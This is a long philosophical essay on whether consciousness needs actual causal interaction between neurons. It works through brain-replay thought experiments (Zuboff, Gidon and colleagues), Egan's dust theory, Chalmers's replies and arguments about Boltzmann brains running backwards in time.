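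The estimate also depends on how strong an influence must be to count as a link. If any gravitational pull is enough, every atom is linked to every other, and almost any pattern of links can be found. A stricter standard would require one atom's movement to be responsible for the next in the way that a nerve signal is responsible for a firing. Most selections of atoms would fail this standard, because countless atoms outside the selection also push on each one. Anyone who drops counterfactual robustness to count the victim as being in pain therefore needs a demanding account of actual causation to avoid attributing the same pain to the wall.

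## A brain whose recorded activity is replayed

Maudlin and Bishop kept everything a machine does during one run and removed what it would have done on other runs. In a replay, every neuron fires exactly when it did before, but a device makes it fire, and the neurons that originally drove it no longer affect its firing.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

The idea comes from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), about a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to give it the firing patterns of pleasant experiences, such as looking into a frozen pond through a hole in the ice. They accept that what a person experiences depends on the pattern of activity in the nervous system.

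One night, a drunk watchman splits the brain in two. The scientists consider joining the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late and garble the pattern. Instead, they give each half a cartridge that plays the impulses the other half would have sent, at the right moments. Since no signal has to cross between the halves, they can sit in laboratories on different sides of town.

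A colleague called Cassander objects that the scientists have given up causal connection, which might be essential to the experience. The others answer that neither half of the brain could register where its impulses came from, and that the brain would report the same enjoyment as before if they connected a mouth to it. They use the same argument to justify dropping one condition after another.

| Condition given up | What the scientists then allow |
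|---|---|
| Nearness | The halves lie in separate baths |
| Causal connection | A cartridge supplies the impulses from the other half |
| Simultaneity | One half runs its part of the pattern on another day |
| Spatial arrangement | The pieces face in any direction |
| Identity of the cells | A fresh neuron of the same kind replaces a worn one |

Ten centuries later, when each neuron has its own bath and attendant, an attendant called Spoilar follows the reasoning to its conclusion. If position and identity don't matter, one neuron can fire for all neurons of its kind. If timing doesn't matter either, it needs to fire only once. Such firings already happen in every living brain, so every possible experience already exists and the project is pointless. Spoilar's own beliefs about brains also rest on experiences that might exist only in this scattered way, so the theory undermines its own evidence.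 He concludes that Cassander must be at least partly right.

The story shows that at least one of the abandoned conditions matters, but not which one. Requiring the right order of firing would not stop the argument, because the attendants already keep that order. A second Spoilar also points out that their own heads contain so many active neurons that the right kinds are always firing somewhere at the right moment. Requiring causal connection would stop the argument at the first cartridge. Requiring nearness would stop it too, but it is harder to see why a few centimetres should matter if the signals still get through.

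Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who published the story in their anthology *The Mind's I*, replied that Zuboff says too little about the cartridges. They compare these to cartridges that would supply ten channels of television during a strike. Someone would have to film real events or draw every frame, and only the real world has enough detail to supply such a signal for long. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a record of 10¹¹ neurons would take about 12.5 terabytes per second. But their objection concerns where the record came from, and a recording of a real brain comes from that brain.

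They also ask whether printing the alphabet once would make all other books unnecessary. This is a good objection to Spoilar's single neuron, because a book depends on how its letters are arranged. It is a weaker objection to a replay inside an intact skull, where every neuron still fires in the same place and at the same time, and only the causes of the firings have changed.

### Recording and replaying the sight of green

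In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) proposed an experiment based on the story. It would use the voltage clamp, a standard laboratory technique in which an amplifier injects whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. If the chosen voltage follows a recording of an earlier pulse, the neuron repeats that pulse. Researchers have done this at a giant synapse in the squid, where the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the natural pulse.

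Recording and replaying the activity of a whole human brain is a distant prospect. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels. Even if each channel recorded a different neuron, 10¹¹ neurons would require about 1.5 million such arrays.

In the thought experiment, a participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she consciously sees it, while equipment records every pulse in every neuron. The working hypothesis is that the firing of neurons causes consciousness. The experimenters then change her brain in three steps, and the reader has to decide at each one whether she still experiences green.

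In the first step, clamps force every neuron through its recorded pulses with no green light present. Suppose one neuron made another fire during the recording. Both fire again at the same times, but now the clamps cause both pulses. The participant also presses the button, but only because the clamps also drive her motor neurons, so the press is not evidence that she sees anything. Anyone who answers "no" at this step has to accept that exactly the same firing can occur both with and without an experience, and so that something other than the firing matters.

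Those who answer "yes" go on to the second step, in which light blocks specially modified receptors at all the synapses in her brain. Pulses can no longer pass from neuron to neuron, but the neurons fire as before because the clamps already determined their firing. Anyone who says that she loses the experience only at this step must hold that events at the synapses matter to experience even when they don't affect which neurons fire.

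That position has some physical basis. During the first step, pulses still released chemical signals, and currents still flowed in the branches of the receiving cells. The clamps only stopped those currents from changing the voltage of the cell bodies. Blocking the receptors removes the currents, so the brain changes physically. Gidon and colleagues say that their hypothesis could include other processes, such as calcium levels, the release of chemical signals and the activity of glial cells, if experimenters recorded and replayed those as well. Some of them would be harder, or even impossible, to replay.

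In the third step, surgeons cut out the participant's visual cortex and keep it alive. At first they leave it in place, with clamps still driving all its neurons. Anyone who first answers "no" here has to explain why cutting the tissue matters when blocking the synapses did not. The surgeons then move the visual cortex away from the rest of the brain. Anyone who first answers "no" at this stage makes consciousness depend on distance, which raises the question of whether the size of an animal's brain affects its consciousness for the same reason. A reader who still answers "yes" has no obvious reason to change that answer after further cuts. If the answer stays "yes" throughout, single neurons scattered across the world together experience green.

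### Where people draw the line

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro ran an informal poll on Twitter about a very similar case, in which someone waves at themselves in a mirror for 30 seconds. The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* gives the results.

| During the replay | Still see themselves waving |
|---|---|
| The neurons are in place and connected | 70% |
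| Researchers block the synapses | 28% |
| Laboratories around the world each hold some of the neurons | 24% |
| A mistake about time zones also scrambles the order | 11% |

The largest drop comes when the synapses are blocked. If the clamps override everything else, the synapses had already stopped affecting the firing, so the causal relations that produced the original pattern were gone before most respondents changed their minds. Some respondents may have cared about the connections for their own sake. Others may have pictured the recording as an extra push to a brain that was still working normally. One commenter on the post expected the two sources of activity to clash and produce chaos. We can't tell from an informal poll which of these interpretations is right.

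The post draws the line at the blocked synapses because of memory. The brain is thought to store memories in the strengths of synapses, so a person whose synapses were blocked couldn't recall earlier events during the replay or remember the replay afterwards, when the 30 seconds would seem to her like a blackout. This is a reason to doubt that the replay is part of her continuing mental life, but it doesn't show that she feels nothing at the time, since people forget many of their dreams.

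Memory is equally unreliable as evidence for experience. If the synapses still work, the replay would probably strengthen many of the same connections as the original activity did, because the same cells fire in the same order. After the clamps are removed, the participant might sincerely remember seeing green a second time. If the firing was enough to form that memory, she would have it even if she had felt nothing during the replay.

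### What theories of consciousness imply

Gidon and colleagues propose the replay as a test of whether theories of consciousness are complete. They find that several well-known theories give no reason why the participant would lose consciousness at any step.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | When the participant loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | The firing of particular neurons | At no step |
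| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | At no step |
| Global workspace theory | Information broadcast across the brain | At no step the theory specifies |
| Higher-order theory | Processing that concerns one's own mental states | At no step the theory specifies |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | When surgeons remove the visual cortex |
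| Integrated information theory | The brain's causal structure | When the replay begins |
| Searle's biological naturalism | The brain's causal powers | Unclear |

They also apply the test to a theory of their own, in which consciousness depends on signals that reach certain large cells of the cortex through their long upper branches. The clamps bypass those branches and directly produce the output the cells would have had. The theory leaves open whether the signals matter in themselves or only because of the output, so it doesn't settle whether the replayed brain is conscious.

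Gidon and colleagues argue that most of the theories need an extra assumption to avoid implying that scattered brains are conscious, either that the brain's three-dimensional structure is essential or that the neurons must affect one another. They suspect that such an assumption would be ad hoc. That is a fair challenge to a theory about the firing of particular cells, but less fair to theories about feedback and broadcasting, which are causal by definition. In a replay, the "receiving" areas would do the same things whatever the "broadcasting" area did, so a supporter of global workspace theory could deny that any broadcasting takes place without adding anything to the theory.

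Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with the heart and the stomach. If someone recorded the activity of every heart muscle cell and replayed it, the heart would still pump blood, although its cells no longer triggered one another. A stomach whose activity was replayed would still digest food. They ask why consciousness should be different.

One answer is that pumping is something the heart does to the blood, so it doesn't matter what makes the muscle contract. The brain has effects of this kind too, and the replay preserves them, since the participant presses the button. The dispute is over whether experience is like pumping or like something that exists only while the parts interact, such as a conversation. Two loudspeakers playing the two halves of a recorded telephone call produce the same sounds as the call, but neither loudspeaker is responding to the other.

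The answer would matter if a laboratory replayed the brain activity of an animal in agony. The animal would suffer again on a theory that requires only the firing, but if consciousness also requires the neurons to affect one another, it would feel nothing during the replay, however much it appeared to be in pain.

### Five simulated neurons

In the 2022 experiment, the clamps replace the normal causal interactions between neurons. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) presents a replay that leaves those interactions in place and tests it in a computer model.

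The model has five identical cortical neurons, labelled a to e and arranged in a ring. Each receives signals from the three before it, so d receives signals from a, b and c. Two input nodes, which stand for the relay between the eyes and the cortex, drive a and b. After each pulse, the connections between cortical neurons fall to half strength and recover with a time constant of one second, which prevents runaway excitation.

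Green light turns on both input nodes. Neurons a and b then fire, and their combined signals make the other three neurons fire. Red light makes only b fire and blue light makes only a fire, and neither signal alone is enough to make the other three fire. The network stands in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks produces an experience, so nobody has to believe that it sees colours.

Gidon and colleagues recorded the voltage of each cortical neuron under green light and replayed it in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage with the recorded one, whatever signals the neuron receives. A feedback replay works like a voltage clamp, comparing each neuron's voltage with the recording at every moment and injecting current only to correct a difference. The table shows what the feedback replay did under different lights.

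| Light during the replay | Current injected into a | Current injected into b | Neurons that fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Replaces its missing input | Replaces its missing input | All five |
| Red | Replaces its missing input | None | All five |
| Green | None | None | All five |

With no light, the clamp injected the same current into b that b's input node had supplied during the recording. With red light, b received its normal input, so the clamp injected current only into a. With green light, the clamp injected nothing. The input nodes drove a and b, which drove the other neurons through their ordinary connections, as they would have without the clamp.

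The clamp still changed how the network would have responded to other colours. If the light had been red, only neuron b would have fired with the clamp off, but all five neurons would have fired with it on. The clamped network responds the same way to every colour, so it no longer distinguishes green from the others. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". They conclude that a functionalist who thinks this computation produces an experience must also think that the clamp can change or abolish the experience while doing nothing to the neurons.

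In 2022, they judged that functionalist theories could allow the participant to stay conscious during the replay. In the 2025 paper, they argue that the replay changes a system's functional organisation and so, on a functionalist view, changes its consciousness. This later view is closer to Chalmers's account of implementation, which requires more than going through the right states once.

They also describe the experiment as a Turing machine. In the feedforward version, the machine follows the recorded moves and never uses its table of rules. In the feedback version, the table still determines each move, while a monitor checks it against the recording. With the original tape, the monitor never corrects anything.

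The clamp stays completely idle only if the new activity exactly matches the recording. The model's input nodes fire at random times, so the same random pulses would have to occur again, along with the same colour. Living neurons are noisier still, and Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that a clamp on real tissue would have to cancel the new noise and put the recorded noise back. The idle clamp is therefore an idealisation for a brain, though a deterministic computer program restarted from the same state with the same input would meet the condition exactly.

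### Does the idle clamp change anything that matters?

A functionalist can accept the result. The clamped network is organised differently, because it would not respond to red light as the unclamped network would, so it could also differ in consciousness. The metal blocks in Maudlin's Olympia led to the same position, but a clamp is much easier to switch on and off. Suppose someone switches it on and off every second while a person looks at a green light. On this view, her experience might come and go each second, even though every neuron does the same thing with the same immediate causes, and she would never mention a change.

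Chalmers imagined switching between neurons and a silicon backup, and found it hard to believe that experience could flip back and forth unnoticed. His principle doesn't rule out this case, because the clamp, unlike the backup, changes the brain's organisation. He could also repeat his answer to Bishop, that a system unable to respond to anything new isn't rational and so can't be expected to notice. But here the person's neurons still drive one another as they do in any rational person looking at a green light.

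Integrated information theory has the same consequence, because it measures a system's possible transitions and the clamp restricts them. Gidon and colleagues note that this is consistent with the theory, which does not tie consciousness to a system's current activity.

Another functionalist could say that the clamp is part of the surroundings, like the packing around the fragile glass, and only blocks the neurons' dispositions. Gidon and colleagues reply that the clamp changes which states the network can reach, so it is part of the computation even if it looks external.

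The appeal to surroundings is also too permissive on its own. During a feedforward replay, the neurons still keep their dispositions and would respond normally if someone switched the device off. If keeping these dispositions were enough, a brain would be conscious while no neuron affected another's firing. The functionalist therefore has to add that the neurons must exercise their dispositions during the run, which they do when the clamp is idle but not when a recording overrides them.

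Kanai and Ma offer a rule that could support this addition. They reject a "trace player", which stores the outputs of one run and displays them in order, because it would not respond to changes as the original system would. They also count only the components that help produce the system's present state, so a dormant backup can't make a machine conscious.

Kanai and Ma aimed the second rule at idle machinery that seems to add possible responses, whereas the clamp removes possible responses. Applied literally, the rule excludes the clamp because removing it would change nothing in the run, so the neurons would keep their organisation. But they also identify a system's organisation by how it responds to interventions, and an experimenter who disturbed a clamped neuron would see the disturbance disappear. Their account has a clear implication here only if the experimenter may disconnect the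 clamp before testing.

### Causes with a perfect backup

Someone who bases consciousness on actual causes has a simpler answer, which is that the experience is present when the clamp is idle, because the neurons are driving one another, and absent when the clamp drives them. This answer fits the description of the simulation well, but it depends on an account of causation on which the neurons drive one another even while a perfect backup is ready to take over.

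The two-neuron circuit shows the difficulty. Neuron A fires at step 4 and makes B fire at step 5. Suppose a feedback clamp on B holds the original recording. The clamp does nothing on this run, because B's firing matches the recording.

| | Clamp free to act | Clamp current fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A fires at step 4, as it did | B fires | B fires |
| An experimenter silences A | B fires because of the clamp | B stays silent |

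With the clamp free to act, B would have fired whatever A did, so B's firing doesn't depend on A's. Lewis's chains of dependence solve this problem for a backup that shuts off once A's signal is on its way, but a clamp that corrects B instantly never shuts off. It would have made B fire even if the signal had vanished just before reaching B, so B's firing doesn't depend on the signal's arrival, which is the last step the chain needs.

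On that analysis, A did not cause B to fire, even though A's pulse travelled along the fibre and opened B's channels as usual. Gidon and colleagues avoid this result by replacing Lewis's view of causation with a mechanistic one. An interventionist can avoid it by holding the clamp's current at its actual value, zero, and then silencing A. B then depends on A again, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Defenders of actual causes can therefore keep using counterfactuals if they choose carefully what to hold fixed.

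The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar device in 1969 in an argument about moral responsibility. In his example, a device in Jones's brain would force him to commit an immoral act if he decided not to. Jones commits the act for his own reasons, so the device never operates. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

Gidon and colleagues imagine replacing Frankfurt's device with their own, which would monitor every neuron. If alternatives are necessary for consciousness, Jones might then have acted voluntarily without being fully conscious. Frankfurt's example makes it easier to believe that unused alternatives can be irrelevant. However, responsibility plausibly depends on why someone acted, and experience might depend on something else.

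Gidon and colleagues suggest that consciousness may depend on "natural" counterfactuals, meaning how living tissue would respond to changes in temperature or acidity, for example. In their view, nobody can erase these without altering the brain's structure or dynamics. But if a temperature change altered a neuron's voltage, the clamp would correct that too. One could reply that the tissue keeps its natural responses and the clamp only blocks their effects, but a functionalist can say the same about computational responses.

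### Driving only part of a brain

A pair of glasses that turned every colour green would also prevent the brain from responding to red. Gidon and colleagues accept that such glasses leave the computation behind the experience intact, and they treat a replay of the input nodes the same way. Moving the recording inward from the eyes, one group of neurons at a time, produces a series of cases that ends with the replay of the whole brain.

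A neuron driven by a feedforward recording is no longer affected by other neurons, but it still affects those that the recording doesn't drive. The five-neuron ring has 15 connections between cortical neurons, three into each. If the recording drives only neuron a, the three connections into neuron a no longer affect its firing, and the other 12 work as before. Each additional neuron the recording drives leaves three fewer working connections, so none work when it drives all five.

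It also matters how a partial replay is spread over time. Suppose a simulated brain runs in millisecond steps, and each state depends only on the one before. If a recording drives a random one per cent of the neurons throughout, a particular chain of 100 firings, each helping to cause the next, has about a 37 per cent chance of remaining unbroken, and a working brain has vast numbers of other routes. If the recording instead drives every neuron for one millisecond in each hundred, it supplies the same share of the activity but cuts every causal chain once every 100 milliseconds. A theory based on actual causes would therefore need to specify how long a causal chain an experience requires.

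Reusing stored results doesn't always amount to a replay. Hashlife, a program that runs the grid of cells called the Game of Life, stores what certain patterns turn into and looks up the result when they recur. If someone changes the current pattern, the program retrieves or calculates a different result. Later states still depend on earlier ones, as they do with a lookup table keyed to states, whereas a recording continues the same way whatever state precedes it.

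It is harder to say what happens to experience along the series. The live neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers's replacement argument, which Bishop adapted for his deletions, seems to apply here too, since experience would have to vanish suddenly, fade unnoticed or survive to the end. If it survived, a full replay would be conscious.

Mallah (2009), in *The partial brain thought experiment*, imagines removing parts of a brain and supplying what remains with exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. As more is removed, the remaining part still works perfectly. Mallah argues that consciousness must gradually vanish in this case, by becoming more and more partial rather than by fading. For example, if a device replaced the visual areas, the person might still consciously think "that is green" even though the visual experience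 was gone.

This answers Bishop, because it describes how experience could disappear along such a series without dimming or a sudden jump. As Mallah recognises, it also gives dualists a way to resist Chalmers's original argument, since they could say that each silicon chip removes a piece of consciousness and leaves the rest at full strength. The answer is less decisive for a replay than for removal. In a replay the driven neurons still fire, so anyone who thinks that firing is enough for experience will deny that any part of it is missing.

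In Zuboff's story, the first cartridges replay only the signals that used to cross between the two halves of the brain, and each half still works normally inside. Someone who thinks consciousness requires actual causes could say that each half has its own experience, while nothing has the experience of the whole brain. Each further round of cutting makes the connected pieces smaller. It takes 37 rounds of halving to reduce 10¹¹ neurons to single cells, and the experience could become too partial to count as anyone's well before the last round.

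Implants already drive small parts of the brain. Blind people with electrodes in the visual cortex can have visual experiences, sometimes in colour, when the electrodes stimulate nearby neurons. This shows that a signal from outside can start an experience. But the stimulated neurons pass signals to others that respond normally, so the result doesn't show that a fully driven area would have an experience.

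Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, then beyond some point, adding electrodes so that an implant controls a larger area should make vision worse. They regard replay as a decisive test of whether activity or causation matters. But it is hard to see how the patient could reveal the answer. If the implant reproduced the area's normal output exactly, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals whether or not the driven area contributed any experience, and the patient would describe the same vivid green. If the implant also controlled the areas that produce speech, the recording would produce the description too.

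## Brain states that fit together only by luck

In a replay, the states of a brain fit together because a recording of real activity supplies them all. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), the character Paul Durham comes to believe that a mind doesn't need even a recording. According to his "dust theory", if events anywhere in the universe happen to match the successive states of a mind, that mind exists and has the corresponding experiences. The events can be unrelated, light years apart and in any order.

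### From scrambled computing to dust

Durham arrives at the theory by experimenting on a Copy, a computer simulation of his own brain and body. Normally the computer computes the Copy's states in order. In one experiment, it first computes the state the Copy will be in after ten seconds, then fills in the earlier states in reverse. In others, it divides the work among machines far apart. The Copy notices no difference and seems to live through ten ordinary seconds. Durham concludes that experience doesn't depend on when or where the states occur. He then wonders whether anything has to compute them, or whether random events that fit the pattern would be enough.

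*Dust: why I don't believe it*, an online commentary on the novel, objects that the jump is impossible. The state at ten seconds includes memories of those ten seconds, and no computer could produce them without working through the events remembered. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers first posted in 2007, Egan agrees that this is almost certainly true of a simulated body and brain. He suggests a possible version in which the computer reaches the final state by running through all ten seconds in some obscure code, and only then writes out states in the Copy's usual format.

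The change matters because the states in the usual format no longer produce one another.

| How the states come about | Where the state at second 5 comes from | Effect of changing one neuron at second 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on one machine | The state before it | Second 5 changes |
| Run divided among machines | The state before it, sent from another machine | Second 5 changes |
| Run in code, then written out in reverse | The coded run | Second 5 stays the same, because the computer has already written it |
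| Dust | Unrelated events | Second 5 stays the same |

The states written out in reverse are a playback of a complete simulation that ran in code, with each state producing the next. If the Copy experienced anything, the experience may have belonged to that coded run. The last row is the only case where nothing computes any of the states. None of Durham's experiments tests this case, because a computer computed the states in all of them.

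Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state and program already determine what it will remember and say afterwards, however the computer arranges the computation.

Schwitzgebel (2009), in *The Dust Hypothesis*, sets out a similar argument without the fiction. Its premises are that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, what order its states occur in by outside time, or whether it has any connection to the world around it. A mind could also exist for one second in every ten, or have half its parts in Paris and half in Rio, as long as the halves stayed in constant communication. It then seems that if equivalents of all your mental states exist, at whatever times and places, a duplicate of you exists too. A large enough universe would be full of such duplicates.

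Schwitzgebel considers this absurd and asks which step to reject. The weak step appears to be the move from Paris and Rio to scattered equivalents, since it drops the constant communication without comment. Requiring causation between the states would block that move, but Schwitzgebel hesitates to require it because of another case. Suppose something destroys you, and at the same instant an exact duplicate appears elsewhere by pure chance. Your stream of thought seems to continue in the duplicate, and you could not tell that anything had happened. If a stream of thought can survive one transition that happens by chance, perhaps it could survive even if every transition happened that way.

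However, only one state in that case arises by luck. A working brain produced everything before it, and another produces everything after it. Someone who thinks experience needs causes can say that there were two stretches of experience, linked only by resemblance. On that view, if each state followed the last only by luck, there would be no causally connected stretch and so no experience.

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Pete Mandik suggests that a momentary slice of someone dancing the Charleston might be identical to a slice of someone dancing the Funky Chicken, so there may be no fact about which dance a lone slice belongs to. Remembering what one wrote a moment ago may also take time, in which case no instant contains it. Schwitzgebel tells another commenter that the slices can be as thick as necessary, although thick ones will be rarer. But a slice thick enough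 to contain a thought also contains states that cause later states, so it no longer shows that a mind can exist without causes.

### Egan's doubts and Chalmers's reply

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, although he has never heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. He doubts it because the world is so orderly. A mind needs some internal order to last, but it doesn't need the same physical laws to hold everywhere around it. Egan argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful world by billions to one, so we should expect to see chaos around us, but we don't.

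This is good evidence against the claim that all arrangements are equally real. It is little help in deciding whether a particular lucky sequence would be conscious, because a world with uniform laws could contain a few such sequences without anyone noticing.

David Chalmers discusses the theory in his book *Reality+* (2022), which argues that virtual worlds are real because a simulation has the same causal structure as the world it simulates. He therefore has to explain why dust doesn't have that structure too. If it did, every possible world would be real and his thesis would be trivial. In an interview about the book, Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he describes the dust as a set of entities that don't even have positions in space or time. Unlike the circuits in a computer, they have no patterns of cause and effect, and nothing about them settles what would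 have happened if one of them had been different.

Chalmers makes the same demand of physical computation in general in *Précis of Reality+*. The blog post *Information, computation, and reality* (2022) notes that this demand also excludes a rock, as in Chalmers's answer to Putnam. Dust is easier to exclude, since a rock at least has a single history for a mapping to follow.

Chalmers mentions that he and Egan exchanged emails about this and that Egan defended a different theory of causation. On his page for readers, Egan summarizes his view that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. On that view, it makes no sense to require causes in addition to the right correlations.

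But the dust may not have the right correlations. If someone tosses two coins together a thousand times and keeps only the tosses in which they match, the coins agree in every toss kept, even though they are uncorrelated. Finding a mind in the dust requires selecting events in the same way. Egan would need an account on which a match among selected events is enough for causation, whatever happens in the rest of the dust.

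### Three ways for chance to make a brain

Chance could also assemble an actual brain, without anyone selecting events. In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our part of the universe might be a rare patch of order in a vast, disordered whole. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. In a system at maximum entropy, the probability of a chance fall in entropy of ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small patches of order are far more common than large ones. A single brain with false memories requires a much smaller fall in entropy than a planet of people, so chance would produce many more lone brains than inhabited planets. Physicists call these lone brains Boltzmann brains.

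Carroll (*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, 2017) estimates how often Boltzmann brains would form in the nearly empty space of the far future. The thermal particles there would have so little energy that making a brain would use up about 10⁶⁶ of them. This gives a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that the unit of time makes no difference. Such brains may never form at all. Carroll argues that in some theories empty space eventually reaches a quantum state in which nothing changes, so no fluctuations happen, although other physicists dispute this.

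Carroll also quotes an argument by Richard Feynman, similar to Egan's, that if the order we see were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new. Carroll's own objection is that anyone who believed they were probably a Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust the observations behind the physics that led them to believe it. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments on both sides often rest on hidden assumptions about one another and can easily become circular. Whether a brain made by chance would be conscious is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how much of the brain's activity is due to chance.

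| What happens | What chance supplies | Why each state follows the last |
|---|---|---|
| A brain forms and then works normally | One complete brain | Its neurons drive one another |
| A brain runs backwards while it forms | An exact arrangement of all the molecules | The laws of physics carry the arrangement through |
| Chance picks every state afresh | Every state | No reason |

The brain that forms and then works normally is the easiest to judge. It remembers events that never happened, but its present states cause its later ones as in any other brain, and it passes the flip test. Theories based only on what a system is doing now, or would do if disturbed, give no reason to treat it differently from a brain that grew in the usual way.

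A particular sequence of brain states is far less likely to arise by chance if every state is picked at random than if only the first one is. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, has 302 neurons. Suppose, as a simplification, that each is either on or off and that the sequence lasts 100 steps. If chance sets only the first state and the worm's wiring determines the rest, the probability of getting the sequence is 1 in 2³⁰², or about 1 in 8 × 10⁹⁰. If each neuron's value at each step is an independent coin toss, all 30,200 tosses have to match, and the probability is about 1 in 10⁹⁰⁹¹. Real neurons are often silent, but even if each one is on in only 5 per cent of steps and the random process has the same bias, the probability of a typical sequence is still about 1 in 10²⁶⁰⁰.

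These figures apply to a worm whose body already exists, whereas Carroll's also covers the formation of the matter. If 100 new brains had to form one after another from nearly empty space, each supplying a single state, the exponents would add and the rate would be about e^(−10⁶⁸).

Dust needs far less luck because its states can turn up anywhere and in any order. A collection of 10⁹⁴ random states of 302 neurons would almost certainly include every possible state, including those of every possible worm life. But someone still has to list which states to take and in what order. That list would be as long as a record of the activity, so the pattern is in the list, as it was in Putnam's mapping.

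If chance picks every state afresh, in one place and in the right order, no list is needed. Real neurons fire, and an observer would see the same activity as in a living worm. Someone who thinks the pattern of firing is enough should count this as the same experience, if worms have any. On Chalmers's view it is not the same experience, because silencing a neuron would not change what the others did next. The case is a clear example of a pattern without causes, but it is so strange and rare that anyone's intuition about it is hard to trust. Finney's argument concerns a less contrived case.

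### A brain that runs backwards

Aguirre, Carroll and Johnson (2011) show in *Out of equilibrium* that a Boltzmann brain would more likely form slowly than pop into existence, as people often picture it doing. They imagine a piano in a perfectly sealed box. Over an immense time its strings snap, the wood falls to pieces, and even the atoms decay, until the box contains only a hot gas. If the gas ever turns back into a piano, it will most probably go through roughly the same stages in reverse. Atoms form and join into wood, fragments of wood come together, and sound waves converge on a broken string and drive its ends back together.

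This follows because the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. (Strictly, reversing time also requires swapping particles with antiparticles and left with right, but this makes no practical difference to a piano.) Every path by which a piano can decay therefore has a matching path by which one can form. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) makes the general point that if all we know is that entropy is low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after.

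In the most likely history of such a brain, it slowly gathers as a cold, dead brain and then comes to life. Aguirre and colleagues add that its formation won't exactly mirror its later decay, because some movements in a working brain have a direction. They wonder whether the brain would have "memories of the future" in its last seconds of forming. Carroll thinks it natural to suppose that if the brain is conscious afterwards, it was also conscious while it formed, with its sense of time reversed. He notes that the link between entropy and the sense of time is controversial.

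The programmer Hal Finney built an argument about causation on this backward phase. Finney (2002), in *Re: Causality*, had described the opposing view, held by most functionalists, that a conscious system must have the causal relations of a computation and not just reproduce its states. On this view, causation is a real part of the world, since it separates a mind from an elaborate tape recorder. Around New Year 2009, in the online discussion *Boltzmann Brains, consciousness and the arrow of time*, Finney argued that causation could not have that importance.

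In the two-neuron circuit, A's pulse releases signalling molecules, which spread across a gap and make B fire. In the backward phase, an outside observer would see B fire first. Molecules scattered around the gap would then converge on A and re-enter it just as A fires. B behaves as though A had made it fire, and then A happens to fire at the right moment. People in a larger fluctuation would walk and talk backwards, and they would remember events before they happened and forget them as soon as they occurred.

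Finney says that causation in the ordinary sense is missing here. The events form a consistent pattern only by luck, and we consider this fluctuation only because it is one of the lucky ones. Yet he thinks the brains in it are conscious. The fundamental laws are the same in both directions of time, so it would be remarkable if consciousness depended on the direction. If the backward phase contains consciousness but not causation, then causation can't play a significant part in producing consciousness.

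If the argument works, it is hard to dismiss as a curiosity, because a brain that forms by chance has a backward phase much as it has a forward one. Anyone who accepts Boltzmann brains therefore has to accept a great many backward ones. In the same discussion, Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that if both phases are conscious, we would be about equally likely to be living in either and could not find out which.

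### What a small disturbance does

Papaioannou also questioned whether the backward phase lacks causation. He asked whether it would be an event without a cause if all the air in a room moved to one side because its molecules happened to be heading that way. Every molecule would still move as its earlier position, speed and collisions required. In the backward phase, too, the laws hold at every instant, and the exact state of all the molecules at one moment leads to the exact state at the next, so the luck is in their starting arrangement. The backward phase is therefore very different from a series of states that are each picked at random, where one state doesn't lead to the next at any level.

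Finney could answer that causation between molecules is not enough. The causation that matters to a functionalist is between neurons, and A's firing doesn't make B fire if B fires first. The effect of disturbing the molecules supports this answer. Finney (2005) had noted in *RE: The Time Deniers* that a brain would keep working even if someone considerably changed the thermal motions of its molecules. Making a brain run backwards requires every motion to be extremely precise, and such motions are almost impossible to find, like those that would unscramble an egg.

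The reason is that collisions magnify small errors. If each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's path by ten, an error of one part in 10²⁰ becomes as large as the path itself after 20 collisions, which take far less than a millionth of a second in a liquid. This hardly matters in a normal synapse, because the signalling molecules will spread across the gap whichever paths they take. In the backward phase, however, the molecules have to converge on A, and almost every other set of paths misses it. If someone jolted an ice cube that was forming by chance in a glass of water, it would start to melt again. Similarly, a disturbance would stop a brain from running backwards, and the brain would probably begin to work in the ordinary direction if its surroundings kept it alive.

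So the backward phase fails the flip test. If an experimenter silences A, B has already fired. If the experimenter silences B instead, the whole pattern collapses, whereas A would simply stay silent if B controlled it. A functionalist could conclude that the neurons in the backward phase don't depend on one another in the right way, and that the brain is not conscious until it has finished forming.

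But this use of the test assumes that a disturbance affects only what comes later. The laws of physics also let one change the state of the molecules slightly and calculate what must have come before. For the forward phase, the calculated past contains no orderly brain activity leading up to the altered state, because almost any change to the molecules spoils the exact correlations that their real history left behind. For the backward phase, the same calculation gives a brain that works normally.

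| | Consequences worked out towards later times | Consequences worked out towards earlier times |
|---|---|---|
| Forward phase | The brain keeps working | The orderly pattern collapses |
| Backward phase | The orderly pattern collapses | The brain keeps working |

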